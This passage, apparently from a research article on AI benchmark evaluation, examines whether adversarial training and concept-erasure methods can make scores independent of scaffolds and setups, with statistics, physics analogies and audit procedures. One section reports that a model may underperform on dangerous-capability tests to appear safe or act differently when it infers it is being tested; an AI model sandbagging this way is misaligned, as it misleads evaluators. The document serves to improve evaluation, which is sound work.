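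A second cause is that the scores change while the adversary trains. As described earlier, an update can swap which scores go with which setup, and the adversary then guesses wrong until it catches up. If this keeps happening, its accuracy could average 50%, even though an attacker trained on the frozen scores would be right every time.

The third cause is a shortage of examples. Suppose a scaffold leaves a distinctive error message in one run in a hundred. A sample of 35 runs, the number in the crossed part of SWE-bench Verified, has a 70% chance of containing no such message, and an adversary can't learn a pattern that is missing from its training data. A larger network would not help, because it is more likely to memorize the 35 runs.

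### An attacker with the adversary's own architecture

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) is the standard demonstration that beating an adversary proves little about whether the dependence is gone. The network encoded each tweet as a representation and used it to predict whether the tweet was happy or sad. These labels came from emojis, which had been deleted from the text. An adversary with one hidden layer of 300 units, connected through a gradient reversal layer, was trained to predict the tweet author's race from the same representation. The race labels were estimated from the author's words and location.

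They used 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, balanced so that random guessing would be right half the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. They then froze the network and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. The attacker was right 56.0% of the time.

They repeated the test with other attributes and with a second task, predicting whether a tweet had mentioned another user. The adversary ended near 50% in each case.

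| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training therefore removed some of the information but left a good deal of it. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker for race did even better, at 59.7%.

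The attacker and the adversary had the same architecture, so limited capacity can't explain why the attacker did better. Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether the network had hidden the attribute only in its training tweets. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest. The attackers were right 58% to 64% of the time, so the network had not fully hidden the attribute even in the tweets it was trained on.

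That leaves as the likeliest explanation that the adversary could not keep up as the network changed, but the evidence is mixed. If that were the only problem, restarting the adversary at intervals or letting it train alone for a while before it influenced the network should have helped. Elazar and Goldberg tried both, and neither improved on their other methods. A shortage of examples may also have contributed. The tweets that nearly all attackers classified correctly contained rarer words than the tweets on which the attackers split evenly, and Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the network saw the rare words too seldom to remove their traces.

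Stronger adversaries helped only a little. For sentiment and race, the attacker's accuracy stayed at 56.2% or higher when the adversary had inner layers of 500 to 8,000 units. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 left it at 60.2%, and at 5 the network no longer learned the sentiment task. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its task. The lowest attacker accuracy was 54.1% for gender, with five adversaries, and 53.2% for age, with a $\lambda$ of 5. No single setting worked best in every case, and none removed all the information.

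### Erasure methods since then

Researchers now call this problem *concept erasure*, which means removing an attribute from a representation while keeping the rest. Several recent methods replace the adversary with a direct measure of dependence, as physicists did with distance correlation. The measure is a fixed formula, so the model no longer trains against an adversary that keeps changing. The formula can still miss patterns, and researchers have to estimate it from a limited sample.

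Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, match whole distributions. They look for a smaller set of dimensions in which representations are as similar between groups as within them. On short biographies, an attacker could originally identify gender 99.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the larger group. With 150 dimensions left, the attacker's accuracy was 55.9%, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession had fallen from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, both accuracies were 54.1%. On tweets, an attacker could still identify race about 57% of the time with only 15 dimensions left, compared with 50% for guessing.

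*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which combines the strengths of all correlations between functions of the representation and functions of the attribute into one number. In the paper's tests, attackers scored 8 to 14 points above chance against the best earlier methods and close to chance against the new one.

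HSIC considers only smooth functions, and Akbari and colleagues assume that any real dependence is smooth too. They need a limit like this because, with a jagged enough function, one could find a relationship in any finite sample, even between independent variables. But benchmark scores can contain dependences that aren't smooth. In the tests mentioned earlier, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. A model that solves 287 of 477 problems scores 60.17%, which is impossible with 500 problems, where every score is a multiple of 0.2. The second decimal therefore reveals the setup, but a smooth function barely distinguishes 60.17 from 60.20. This trace has nothing to do with ability, and rounding scores to whole points would remove most of it.

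The method of Simai and colleagues compresses the representation into 512 numbers, and a second network is trained to rebuild the original from these numbers and the attribute. Since this network receives the attribute separately, the 512 numbers don't need to contain it, and an HSIC penalty reduces their dependence on it. Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the 512 numbers are independent of the attribute across the whole population, no attacker can recover the attribute and no other information is lost. But the theorem assumes this independence, and they acknowledge that real training is not guaranteed to achieve it.

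They also used new tweets to test for remaining dependence, randomly shuffling the race labels to estimate how much dependence would appear by chance. They ran 20 tests at each sample size, and about one of the 20 should reject independence by chance.

| Tweets per test | Rejections, mention task | Rejections, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
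| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The erasure looks complete with 1,000 tweets but clearly isn't with 5,000. The choice of attacker also mattered. On the mention task, a four-layer network identified race 52.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for a simple method that copies the label of the most similar tweets.

LEACE has a narrower but exact guarantee. It makes the groups' averages equal on the data used to fit it, so no linear attacker can do better than a constant guess on those data. He, Li and colleagues found that a linear attacker trained and tested on those data scored exactly 0.5 every time. They point out that LEACE's construction guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence about new data.

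| Work | What the method tries to equalize | Guarantee | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and Goldberg, 2018 | The adversary's predictions | None for a real training run | None |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, July 2025 | The groups' whole distributions | Independence if the measure is zero over the population | All, in that ideal case |
| Akbari and colleagues, March 2026 | All smooth relationships (HSIC) | Independence if HSIC is zero over the population | All, in that ideal case |
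| Simai and colleagues, October 2026 | HSIC, while allowing the original to be rebuilt | No other information lost if independence and rebuilding are perfect | All, in that ideal case |
| He, Li and colleagues, November 2026 | The groups' averages, overall or within each diagnosis | Exact on the fitting data | Linear attackers only |

None of these methods guarantees that a nonlinear attacker will fail on new data after a real training run. The newer methods leave less information than the 2018 adversaries, but users still have to measure what remains.

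### What 56% would mean on a leaderboard

An attacker accuracy of only 56% can correspond to a difference of several points in benchmark scores between setups. Suppose half the runs use setup A and half use setup B, and the scores in each setup follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. If the means are $d$ standard deviations apart, the best attacker places a cut-off halfway between them. Its accuracy is $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. An accuracy of 56% gives $d = 0.30$. If the standard deviation within each setup is 12 points, the mean scores differ by 3.6 points.

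A shift of 3.6 points is large near the top of a leaderboard. The six leading models on SWE-bench Pro were all within 4.9 points of each other in the standard scaffold, so a shift of this size could reorder many of them if they had run in different setups. But it leaks only 0.016 bits, so even the best adversary's loss would be 0.984 bits instead of 1.

It also takes many runs to tell 56% from 50%. If the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the difference, she needs about

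$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44}}{0.56 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 540$$

independent test runs. The same calculation gives the smallest shift that she could expect to notice with other numbers of runs.

| Test runs | Attacker's accuracy | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (crossed part of SWE-bench Verified) | 73% | 1.2 | 15 |
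| 143 (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 62% | 0.59 | 7.1 |
| 166 (SWE-bench Verified) | 61% | 0.55 | 6.6 |
| 540 | 56% | 0.30 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 (the size of the tweet test set) | 51% | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The figures for real leaderboards are optimistic because they use every run for testing and leave none for training the attacker. They also treat the runs as independent, although many share a model or a scaffold, and assume two equally common setups, although the 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified are spread over 65 scaffolds. An adversary trained on these records could miss a shift larger than most of the gaps that readers care about.

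### Testing for dependence when ability is held fixed

The calculation so far concerns overall independence. If strong models tend to be run with certain scaffolds, the evaluator wants independence given ability, which is harder to test. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test of conditional independence works in general when the variable held fixed is continuous, as ability is.

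Suppose a test wrongly reports a dependence at most 5% of the time in every case where score and setup are independent given ability. The theorem shows that its chance of detecting a real dependence is then also at most 5%, for every kind of dependence and any number of runs. An evaluator could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

The proof works by encoding one variable inside another. Suppose the score depends on the setup at fixed ability, and one model has an ability of 61.3 and a score of 58. Writing the score into the distant decimals of the ability gives 61.3000000058. This barely changes the number, so any test will give essentially the same results on the altered data. But ability now determines the score, so score and setup are independent given ability. A test that usually detects the dependence in the original case will therefore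 usually raise a false alarm in the altered one. Shah and Peters do this with binary digits and a little added noise. Their proof also covers the case where one of the variables is a label, such as the name of a setup.

The theorem rules out an all-purpose test. An evaluator who has only leaderboard records must assume something about the data to learn anything about dependence at fixed ability. She might assume, for example, that models of nearly equal ability have nearly the same distribution of scores in a given setup. This is reasonable, since nobody chooses a scaffold based on the tenth decimal place of a model's ability. In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) agree that such constructions don't explain why these tests so often fail on real data. They traced false alarms in a widely used family of tests to errors in estimating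 how each variable changes with the one held fixed. If strong models on a leaderboard are usually run with scaffold A, and the evaluator misjudges how quickly scores rise with ability, her error will look like an effect of the scaffold.

Shah and Peters propose a test that makes this requirement explicit. The evaluator predicts the score and the setup separately from ability, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The false-alarm rate is approximately right in large samples if both predictions are reasonably accurate. However, the test can miss dependences that cancel out on average, such as a scaffold that helps strong models as much as it hurts weak ones. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) describes a newer test that had fewer false alarms than earlier methods in most of the paper's experiments, but it also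 relies on accurate estimates.

An evaluator can avoid the theorem in two ways when she designs the experiment. If the variable held fixed has only a few values, she can run an ordinary test within each value and combine the results. For example, she can hold model identity fixed by comparing each model's repeated runs across setups. Grouping models into bands of similar ability is less safe, because stronger models may still favour one scaffold within a band. She can also assign setups to runs at random. She then knows the probability of each setup at every level of ability, and can reassign the labels by the same random procedure to see how large a difference chance would produce. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for leaderboards where developers choose their own setups, but much less so for tests an evaluator designs herself.

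### Checking the score directly

Most of the failures above involve representations with hundreds of numbers. Dividing each of 512 numbers into just "high" and "low" would give $2^{512}$ combinations, and no dataset could show how often each occurs under each attribute. A benchmark score is a single number, so ten score bands and five setups give only 50 combinations, and the evaluator can compare the setups by drawing five histograms. This is the comparison that matters if readers see only the score.

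Histograms can also provide the upper bound that an adversary can't. For every cut-off $t$, let $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the shares of runs in setups A and B that score at most $t$. With equally common setups, an attacker that guesses the setup from a single cut-off is right with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|F_A(t) - F_B(t)|.$$

With 500 independent runs in a setup, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality puts the observed shares within 6.6 percentage points of the true ones at every cut-off at once, with 97.5% confidence. If the largest observed gap between A and B is 5 points, the true gap is at most 5 + 6.6 + 6.6, or about 18 points, with 95% confidence. An attacker that uses a single cut-off can then be right at most about 59% of the time, however much computing power it has. A similar but looser bound applies to attackers that use several cut-offs.

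An evaluator who only wants to detect a difference in averages needs far fewer runs. Detecting a shift of 3.6 points takes about 540 runs with an adversary but only about 340 with an ordinary t test, because scoring the adversary's guesses as right or wrong discards how far apart the scores are. If she runs every model in both setups and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, she needs only about 18 models, or 36 runs.

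Direct checks have limits too. Separate histograms can't show that two models have traded places, so she should also plot each model's score in one setup against its score in the other. Six option orders and four prompt formats already make 24 setups and 276 pairs to compare, and some pairs will look different by chance. If she publishes item results or transcripts beside the score, readers may be able to infer the setup from those, so she still needs attackers to check them.

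### An audit with fresh attackers

An evaluator can combine direct checks and attackers in one procedure and find out how small a dependence the procedure would detect. The steps below assume she has run every model in every setup.

1. Freeze the score and write down the claim, including which setups it covers and whether it concerns overall independence or independence for each model.
2. Divide the models into three groups, one for training the score, one for training attackers and one for the final test. Keep all runs of a model in the same group, and preferably all models from the same developer. He, Li and colleagues separated their data in this way by patient and by person.
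3. Draw the score's histogram for each setup, and compare each model's scores across setups.
4. Train several kinds of attacker from scratch, such as a linear model, a nearest-neighbour method and networks of different sizes, each from several random starting points. Choose the strongest on runs set aside for the purpose, because choosing it on the test runs would exaggerate its accuracy. To check independence for each model, compare each test model's runs with one another, since an attacker can't have learned the names of new models.
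5. Shuffle the setup labels within each model and repeat the whole attack many times. The results show how well attackers do when there is nothing to find.
6. Plant known dependences in the shuffled data and repeat the attack. Record the smallest one that the procedure detects at least 80% of the time.
7. Report the results on the real data together with the smallest detectable dependence of each kind.

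The shuffling in step 5 matters because the noise varies greatly between datasets. He, Li and colleagues used shuffling to decide how far above 0.5 an attacker had to score before they counted the result as leakage. The margin was 0.023 for the face photographs and 0.079 for the chest X-rays, where some combinations of diagnosis and treatment were rare.

In step 6, the evaluator should plant several kinds of dependence, because a procedure that detects one may miss another. She can add a fixed number of points to every score in one setup, or widen the spread of its scores without changing their average. To imitate models whose ranking changes between setups, she can add points to half the models in setup A and to the other half in setup B. For transcripts, she can insert a distinctive phrase into one run in a hundred from a single scaffold. If no attacker finds the phrase, finding nothing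 in the real transcripts doesn't rule out traces that are equally rare.

With 30 test models, two setups and paired differences with a standard deviation of 5 points, the smallest average shift she could reliably detect is about 2.6 points. If she finds nothing, she can report that a shift of 2.6 points or more would probably have shown up. Readers can compare this figure with leaderboard gaps. If two models tested in different setups are 2 points apart, a shift too small for the audit to detect reliably could account for the whole lead.

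## Setups that were not in the training data

An adversary learns only from the setups in its training runs. Even if training removes every trace of those setups from the score, a scaffold released later could still shift it. Particle physicists have studied the same problem by training a classifier on two simulators and testing it on a third.

### A third simulator

Nobody can calculate exactly how quarks and gluons turn into the particles that reach a detector, so simulators use approximate models of this step. The simulators Pythia and Herwig use different models, and physicists often take the difference between their predictions as the uncertainty. In *Les Houches 2023* (2024), LeBlanc, McFayden and Plätzer call such differences a leading source of uncertainty at the Large Hadron Collider and describe the usual estimates as ad hoc.

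In *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, Ghosh and Nachman (2021) tested whether an adversary could reduce this uncertainty. They trained a classifier to tell W-jets from ordinary jets using seven properties, such as the jet's mass. They trained one version on jets from Pythia alone and another on jets from both simulators, alongside an adversary trained to predict from the classifier's output which simulator each jet came from. The adversary also received the jet's true type, so it could learn separate patterns for W-jets and ordinary jets.

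At a threshold that let 10% of W-jets pass, the first classifier also passed one ordinary jet in every N, and N differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig. Adversarial training reduced the difference to about 20%, though the classifier also let through more ordinary jets overall.

They then tested both classifiers on jets from Sherpa, a simulator that neither had seen. The difference between Sherpa and Pythia was nearly the same with and without adversarial training, even though Sherpa uses the same general type of model as Herwig, with a different implementation. A physicist who had only Pythia and Herwig would have halved her estimate of the uncertainty, although the classifier was still about as sensitive as before to a switch from Pythia to Sherpa.

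### A longer calculation

In the second experiment, the nuisance variable was the factorization scale, a number that physicists choose when they calculate collision rates. They calculate a rate as a sum of terms and stop after the first few. The full sum would not depend on the scale, but the shortened sum does. Physicists therefore halve and double the scale and take the resulting change as the uncertainty due to the missing terms.

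Ghosh and Nachman stopped their calculation one term early to use the longer calculation as a stand-in for the truth. Their classifier had to distinguish collisions that produced a single top quark from those that produced a W boson and jets. With the threshold set to keep 10% of the top-quark events, the ordinary classifier let through about one W event in 75. Its rejection of W events was about 15% lower when the top-quark events came from the longer calculation.

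An adversary trained to predict the scale at least halved the classifier's sensitivity to it. But the difference between the shorter and longer calculations stayed about the same or grew, and the classifier let through about twice as many W events.

### Losing the means to measure an uncertainty

This can mislead. In an invented example, Pythia predicts that 100 background events will pass a selection and Herwig predicts 140. The physicist reports 100, give or take 40. The true number is 130, which is inside her range. After adversarial training, Pythia still predicts 100 but Herwig predicts 120, so she reports 100, give or take 20. If the true number is still 130, it is now outside her range.

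The gap between the two simulators was her only evidence of how far a simulator can be from the truth, so Ghosh and Nachman describe closing it as eliminating "the only handle" on the uncertainty. Adding Sherpa to the training would not solve the problem, because a fourth simulator could differ from those three. Ghosh and Nachman advise against training away such uncertainties until physicists know all their sources.

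An evaluator could make the same mistake with scaffolds. Suppose a model's ordinary scores differ by 8 points between two scaffolds, and its trained scores differ by 1 point. If she reports 1 point as the uncertainty due to the scaffold, a reader who uses a third scaffold may still find a difference of 8 points.

### Scaffolds as samples from an open set

The physicists' argument assumes that the known simulators are a small sample of the possible ones. This is true of scaffolds, since developers keep releasing new ones and some now use programs to write them. *DarwinX* (2026) describes such a program, which improved a scaffold on 94 tasks. The resulting scaffold solved 28 of 41 new tasks, more than any off-the-shelf agent in the comparison. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes another, whose scaffold was developed with GPT-5.4 but also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. But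 in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), scaffolds that such programs tuned on 45 tasks brought no average gain on 34 others. A scaffold that is no better overall can still help some models and hurt others.

The argument also assumes that the known samples provide the only evidence about the rest. Evaluators have more to work with than physicists, who often have just two models of this step. The public records of SWE-bench Verified alone cover 65 scaffolds, so an evaluator can keep some of them out of the training. She can also run a new scaffold when it comes out and compare the trained score with the ordinary percentage. These tests recover the evidence that training removed, but she has to pay for new runs and can't rely on agreement among the training setups.

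### Variables that nobody records

Training an adversary requires a label for whatever it has to predict, and evaluators don't record every part of the setup. They often leave out the numerical precision of a model's weights. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran three small open-weight models with 16-bit weights and again with 4-bit weights, which need less memory. The median change in score was 1.7 points, but one score changed by 20.7.

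Evaluation setups can differ even when their recorded settings match. Li and colleagues ran one model through three popular evaluation packages with the same nominal settings, and its scores varied by about 22 points on each of two benchmarks. The packages were scoring different things. For example, one compared the probabilities of the full answers, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. An audit of their own code also found a bug that cut prompts short, and fixing it caused most of the changes between two versions of their results.

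Hardware can have a similar effect. Suppose a scaffold stops any command after five minutes. If a project's tests take four minutes on one machine and six on another, the tests will finish only on the first machine, although both logs show the same limit.

A model may also behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Ecosystem*, a draft textbook chapter, notes that a developer or a model may underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities to appear safe. An evaluator can't tell from her settings whether a model has inferred that it is being tested, because the inference depends on the prompt and its surroundings.

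If an unrecorded variable had the same value in every training run, those runs provide no evidence about other values. If it varied along with the scaffold, the adversary will attribute its effect to the scaffold. A larger adversary or more runs of the same kind would not help in either case.

### Listing every source of variation

Ghosh and Nachman say their objection would no longer apply if physicists could break the uncertainty down into its basic components, each with a clear statistical meaning. Training a classifier to ignore those components would then really reduce the uncertainty. A third simulator would not be a problem, because the components would already cover whatever made it different.

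For some calculations, physicists have begun to draw up such a list. Tackmann (2024), in *Beyond Scale Variations*, starts from a quantity that depends on a small number $\alpha$:

$$f(\alpha) = f_0 + f_1\alpha + f_2\alpha^2 + \dots$$

Suppose physicists have calculated $f_0$ and $f_1$ but not $f_2$. Tackmann keeps $f_2$ in the formula as a *theory nuisance parameter*. It has a true value, which a longer calculation would reveal. Until someone does that calculation, physicists can give $f_2$ a plausible range and use the data to narrow it.

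The factorization scale has no true value. In Tackmann's general account of scale variations, changing a scale by a factor of two shifts the shortened sum by about $0.85\,f_1\alpha^2$, which depends on the known $f_1$ and not on the missing $f_2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $f_1 = 0.5$, the shift is about 0.004. If $f_2$ is 3, the missing term is 0.03, about seven times as large. This helps explain why the adversary in the second experiment removed the effect of the scale but not that of the missing term.

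*High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024) bases its theoretical model on Tackmann's method and lists ten theory nuisance parameters. *Resummed Distribution Functions* (2025) treats the unknown terms of another calculation in a similar way. Because a list of parameters can become too long to use, *EFT Validity and Truncation Uncertainty from few Nuisance Parameters* (2026) combines many correlated parameters into a handful, one for each independent way they can change the prediction.

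However, this progress mostly concerns problems like the second experiment. Tackmann notes that for parton showers, a central part of Pythia and Herwig, physicists don't know even in principle what form the missing terms take. *Iterative HOMER with uncertainties* (2025) uses data to learn the function that governs the step in which particles form, and an uncertainty on that function, instead of choosing between two ready-made models. In a test where the true function was known, the learned function was consistent with it, but the uncertainties were not perfectly calibrated.

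A list for benchmarks would need at least the following variables. The scaffold entries draw on Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who divide a scaffold into six layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability and verification.

| Part of the setup | What to record | Can an evaluator cover every possibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Option order and labels | The order and labels used | Yes |
| Sampling | Temperature, cut-offs and random seed | Yes, within a stated range |
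| Budgets | Tokens, steps, cost and time | Yes, but time limits also depend on the hardware |
| Serving software | Version, numerical precision and machine | Only for existing versions |
| Prompt wording | The full text | No, only examples |
| Tools, memory, checks and retries | The scaffold's code and version | No, only examples |
| Whether the model takes the run for a test | What the model says about it, if anything | No |

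The first three rows resemble theory nuisance parameters because an evaluator can state their possible values in advance. The scaffold is more like a parton shower, because an evaluator can number the scaffolds but can't use those numbers to predict how the next one will behave.

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, came close to testing such a list. They divided a scaffold into five parts: the system prompt, the tools, the feedback from the environment, the handling of old context and the workflow. With three variants of each part, there were 243 possible scaffolds. They trained models in 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of variants from different parts appeared together equally often. They then tested the models in 18 other combinations and in Claude Code, which was not on the list. These are the percentages of tasks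 solved by Qwen3-30B-A3B on one benchmark:

| Training | Original scaffold | 18 new combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 scaffolds | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Training in 18 scaffolds reduced the average drop in new combinations from 11.7 points to 1.0. In Claude Code, which is outside the list, the drop shrank only from 13.8 points to 10.0, so most of it remained, as with Sherpa. Before training, the model scored higher in Claude Code (37.6%) than in the new combinations (34.8%), so Claude Code wasn't harder for it to begin with.

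On two further benchmarks, though, the same model did about as well in Claude Code as in the new combinations. Averaged over all three benchmarks, two model sizes and two training methods, training in 18 scaffolds raised scores by 5.9 points in the new combinations and 5.8 in Claude Code. So varied training helps beyond the list, although steady scores within the list don't guarantee steady scores outside it. Bai and colleagues trained the model being tested, and nobody knows whether a trained score would behave the same way.

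The choice of training scaffolds also affected scores. With a smaller model, training in a random set of 18 scaffolds gave scores 2.6 to 5.0 points lower than training in the balanced set. Training in all 243 also gave lower scores than the balanced set when the total amount of training was the same.

### Adversarial training on unseen domains

Researchers have tested adversaries on unseen data more thoroughly in *domain generalization*, where the aim is to train a classifier on several kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, and use it on another, such as sketches. Each kind of data is called a domain and corresponds to an evaluation setup.

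Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods on seven collections of images, training 45,900 networks in all. The methods included the adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues and plain training on the pooled data. In each test they left one domain out of training and measured accuracy on it. They chose settings such as $\lambda$ in three ways: with held-back examples from the training domains, by leaving out each training domain in turn, and with examples from the test domain. The last way isn't possible in practice, because it uses data nobody would have yet.

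| How they chose the settings | Plain training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.4% |
| Leaving out each training domain in turn | 63.8% | 61.2% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.2% |

Training with an adversary never scored higher on average than plain training. The gap of 2.6 points in the middle row comes mostly from two collections of artificially altered digits, on which the adversary's results varied widely. On the other five collections, the gap is 0.8 points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports scores on the largest collection, DomainNet, of 40.9% for plain training and 38.3% with the adversary.

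A newer comparison found better results for adversarial training. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine sources such as video and sound. One of the methods they compared, JAT, uses gradient reversal. The last column shows the accuracy of a network trained on the new domain itself.

| Task and new domain | Plain training | JAT | Trained on the new domain |
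|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen (video and sound) | 59.8% | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9% | 69.8% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults in new operating conditions | 69.9% | 70.9% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in a new collection of clips | 65.6% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

JAT did better than plain training in all four cases, but except in the kitchens it closed less than a tenth of the gap between plain training and a network whose training data included the new domain. Other methods that don't use an adversary often did better than JAT.

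These experiments measured accuracy, not how much the output revealed about the domain, so they would miss it if an adversary made the output less dependent on a new domain without making it more accurate. Still, they give an evaluator little reason to expect that removing the differences between known scaffolds will make her score more accurate in new ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every method must assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the new one, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

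Plain training also has an advantage on images that it may not have on benchmark records. A picture of a dog has the same label whether it is a photograph or a sketch, so one rule can suit every domain. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that when the right answer for the same input changes with the domain, using a rule that takes the domain into account can do better than simply pooling the data. Agent scores are such a case, because the same percentage is evidence of greater ability in a harder setup.

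### Holding out whole families of scaffolds

An evaluator can test a trained score on scaffolds that were left out of training. A scaffold that shares most of its code with one used in training is hardly new, so she should group scaffolds into families by shared code and design, and hold out a whole family at a time.

A test of a trained score should use new benchmark rules and new tasks. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes scaffold shortcuts that exploit a particular task from those that exploit the benchmark's rules of operation. The second kind still works on new tasks because the rules are the same, so the paper recommends changing the rules as well as the tasks.

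The test could run as follows:

1. Run every model in scaffolds from every family, with several runs per combination.
2. Set aside one family and a group of models.
3. Train the score on the remaining runs. Choose $\lambda$ by leaving out each of the remaining families in turn, without looking at the family set aside.
4. Freeze the score. For each model set aside, subtract its average score in the training scaffolds from its score in the new family.
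5. Report the average of these differences and their spread. The average shows whether the new family raises or lowers all scores, and the spread shows whether it favours some models.
6. Do the same for the ordinary percentage, and check that the trained score still tells strong models from weak ones, since a constant score would pass the other steps.
7. Repeat with each of the other families set aside.

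The most informative comparison is between a trained benchmark score's improvement in the training scaffolds and its improvement in the new family. If the score improves much more in the training scaffolds, as Ghosh and Nachman's classifier did with the known simulators, its stability there is weak evidence that it will be stable in the next scaffold.

The number of families limits what the test can establish, however many runs each one contains. If an evaluator tests a random sample of five families and the score is stable in all of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of all families that would change the score is still 45%. The limit falls to 26% with ten families and 10% with 29. Future scaffolds are not a random sample of past ones, so even these limits are optimistic.

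If the evaluator then retrains the score on all the families, she will have no unseen family left to test the published version on. She can test it only on scaffolds that appear later, so she should keep the weights frozen and repeat steps 4 to 6 whenever an important new scaffold comes out.

### When developers respond to the score

AI developers can change both their models and their scaffolds in response to a score that an evaluator publishes, whereas particle jets don't change when physicists publish a classifier. Developers also often choose the setup in which their own models run.

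Li and colleagues measured how much someone could gain by choosing the setup. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks related to safety and truthfulness. On four, they used 48 setups that differed in the prompt, the number of worked examples, the sampling and the scoring rule. They fixed the list before looking at the results and included only choices they could trace to existing benchmarks, evaluation packages or research papers.

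On XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, each of the six possible rankings of the three models occurred in at least one setup. Five of the six still occurred when Li and colleagues kept only the more conventional setups. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, 23 of the 48 setups reversed the usual order of one pair of models. Li and colleagues counted any lead, however small, and each benchmark had only about 295 questions, so some of the reversals may depend on a few answers. But someone could still use a small lead to claim that one model is safer than another.

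Choosing the best of many setups can also inflate a single score. If a model's scores in 48 setups vary independently around its average with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest will typically be almost 7 points above the average. Training a score not to depend on which of those setups is used would remove most of this advantage.

But training also gives developers a reason to target the items that seemed safest, because the score puts the most weight on them. In the earlier example with two blocks of items, the fully pivotal score used only items A, because the known setups didn't affect them. Suppose a developer learns this and builds a scaffold that adds 8 points on items A and nothing on items B. The pivotal score rises by 8 points, while the best-weighted score, which gives items A a weight of 0.36, rises by only 2.9.

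*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models how a developer seeking the highest published score responds to an evaluator who knows some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on tasks outside it. If she instead draws one task at random from a private list, the developer's best response is to do well on average over all the tasks it thinks might be on the list. The remaining loss to society is small if the developer's expectations are close to what society needs.

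Their theory is about the choice of tasks, but they define a task as any instrument that gives each model a number, which includes a benchmark run in a particular scaffold. An evaluator could therefore keep a private list of scaffolds and draw one after a developer submits a model. A developer who can't predict the scaffold has a reason to make the model work well in many. This requires the evaluator to run the tests herself, so it doesn't protect leaderboards that accept results from developers.

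A single random scaffold gives a noisy score, and using more of them gives the list away faster. Truong and colleagues show that if the evaluator reveals $k$ tasks per round from a universe of $|F|$, the loss after $t$ rounds is at most a fraction

$$\frac{kt}{kt + |F|}$$

of its upper limit. With 200 possible scaffolds and ten revealed each month, the fraction reaches 37.5% after a year. With two revealed each month it is 10.7%, but the noise in each month's score is about 2.2 times as large. These are upper bounds under simplified assumptions about how developers learn. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator can reverse the decline by regularly adding tasks that cover what the old list missed. For a trained score, the same remedy would mean adding new scaffolds and retraining, so scores from different versions would no longer be directly comparable.

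These remedies assume an honest evaluator. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the people who run a benchmark may also gain from the ranking, and that current designs do little about this. Someone who trains a score chooses the training setups, the target and $\lambda$, and each choice can favour particular models. Disclosure helps readers notice such choices, but Li and colleagues warn that someone can pick a favourable setup, disclose it in full and still mislead. They committed to their list of setups before seeing any results, which leaves less room to pick favourable ones.

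## Modelling the setup instead of removing it

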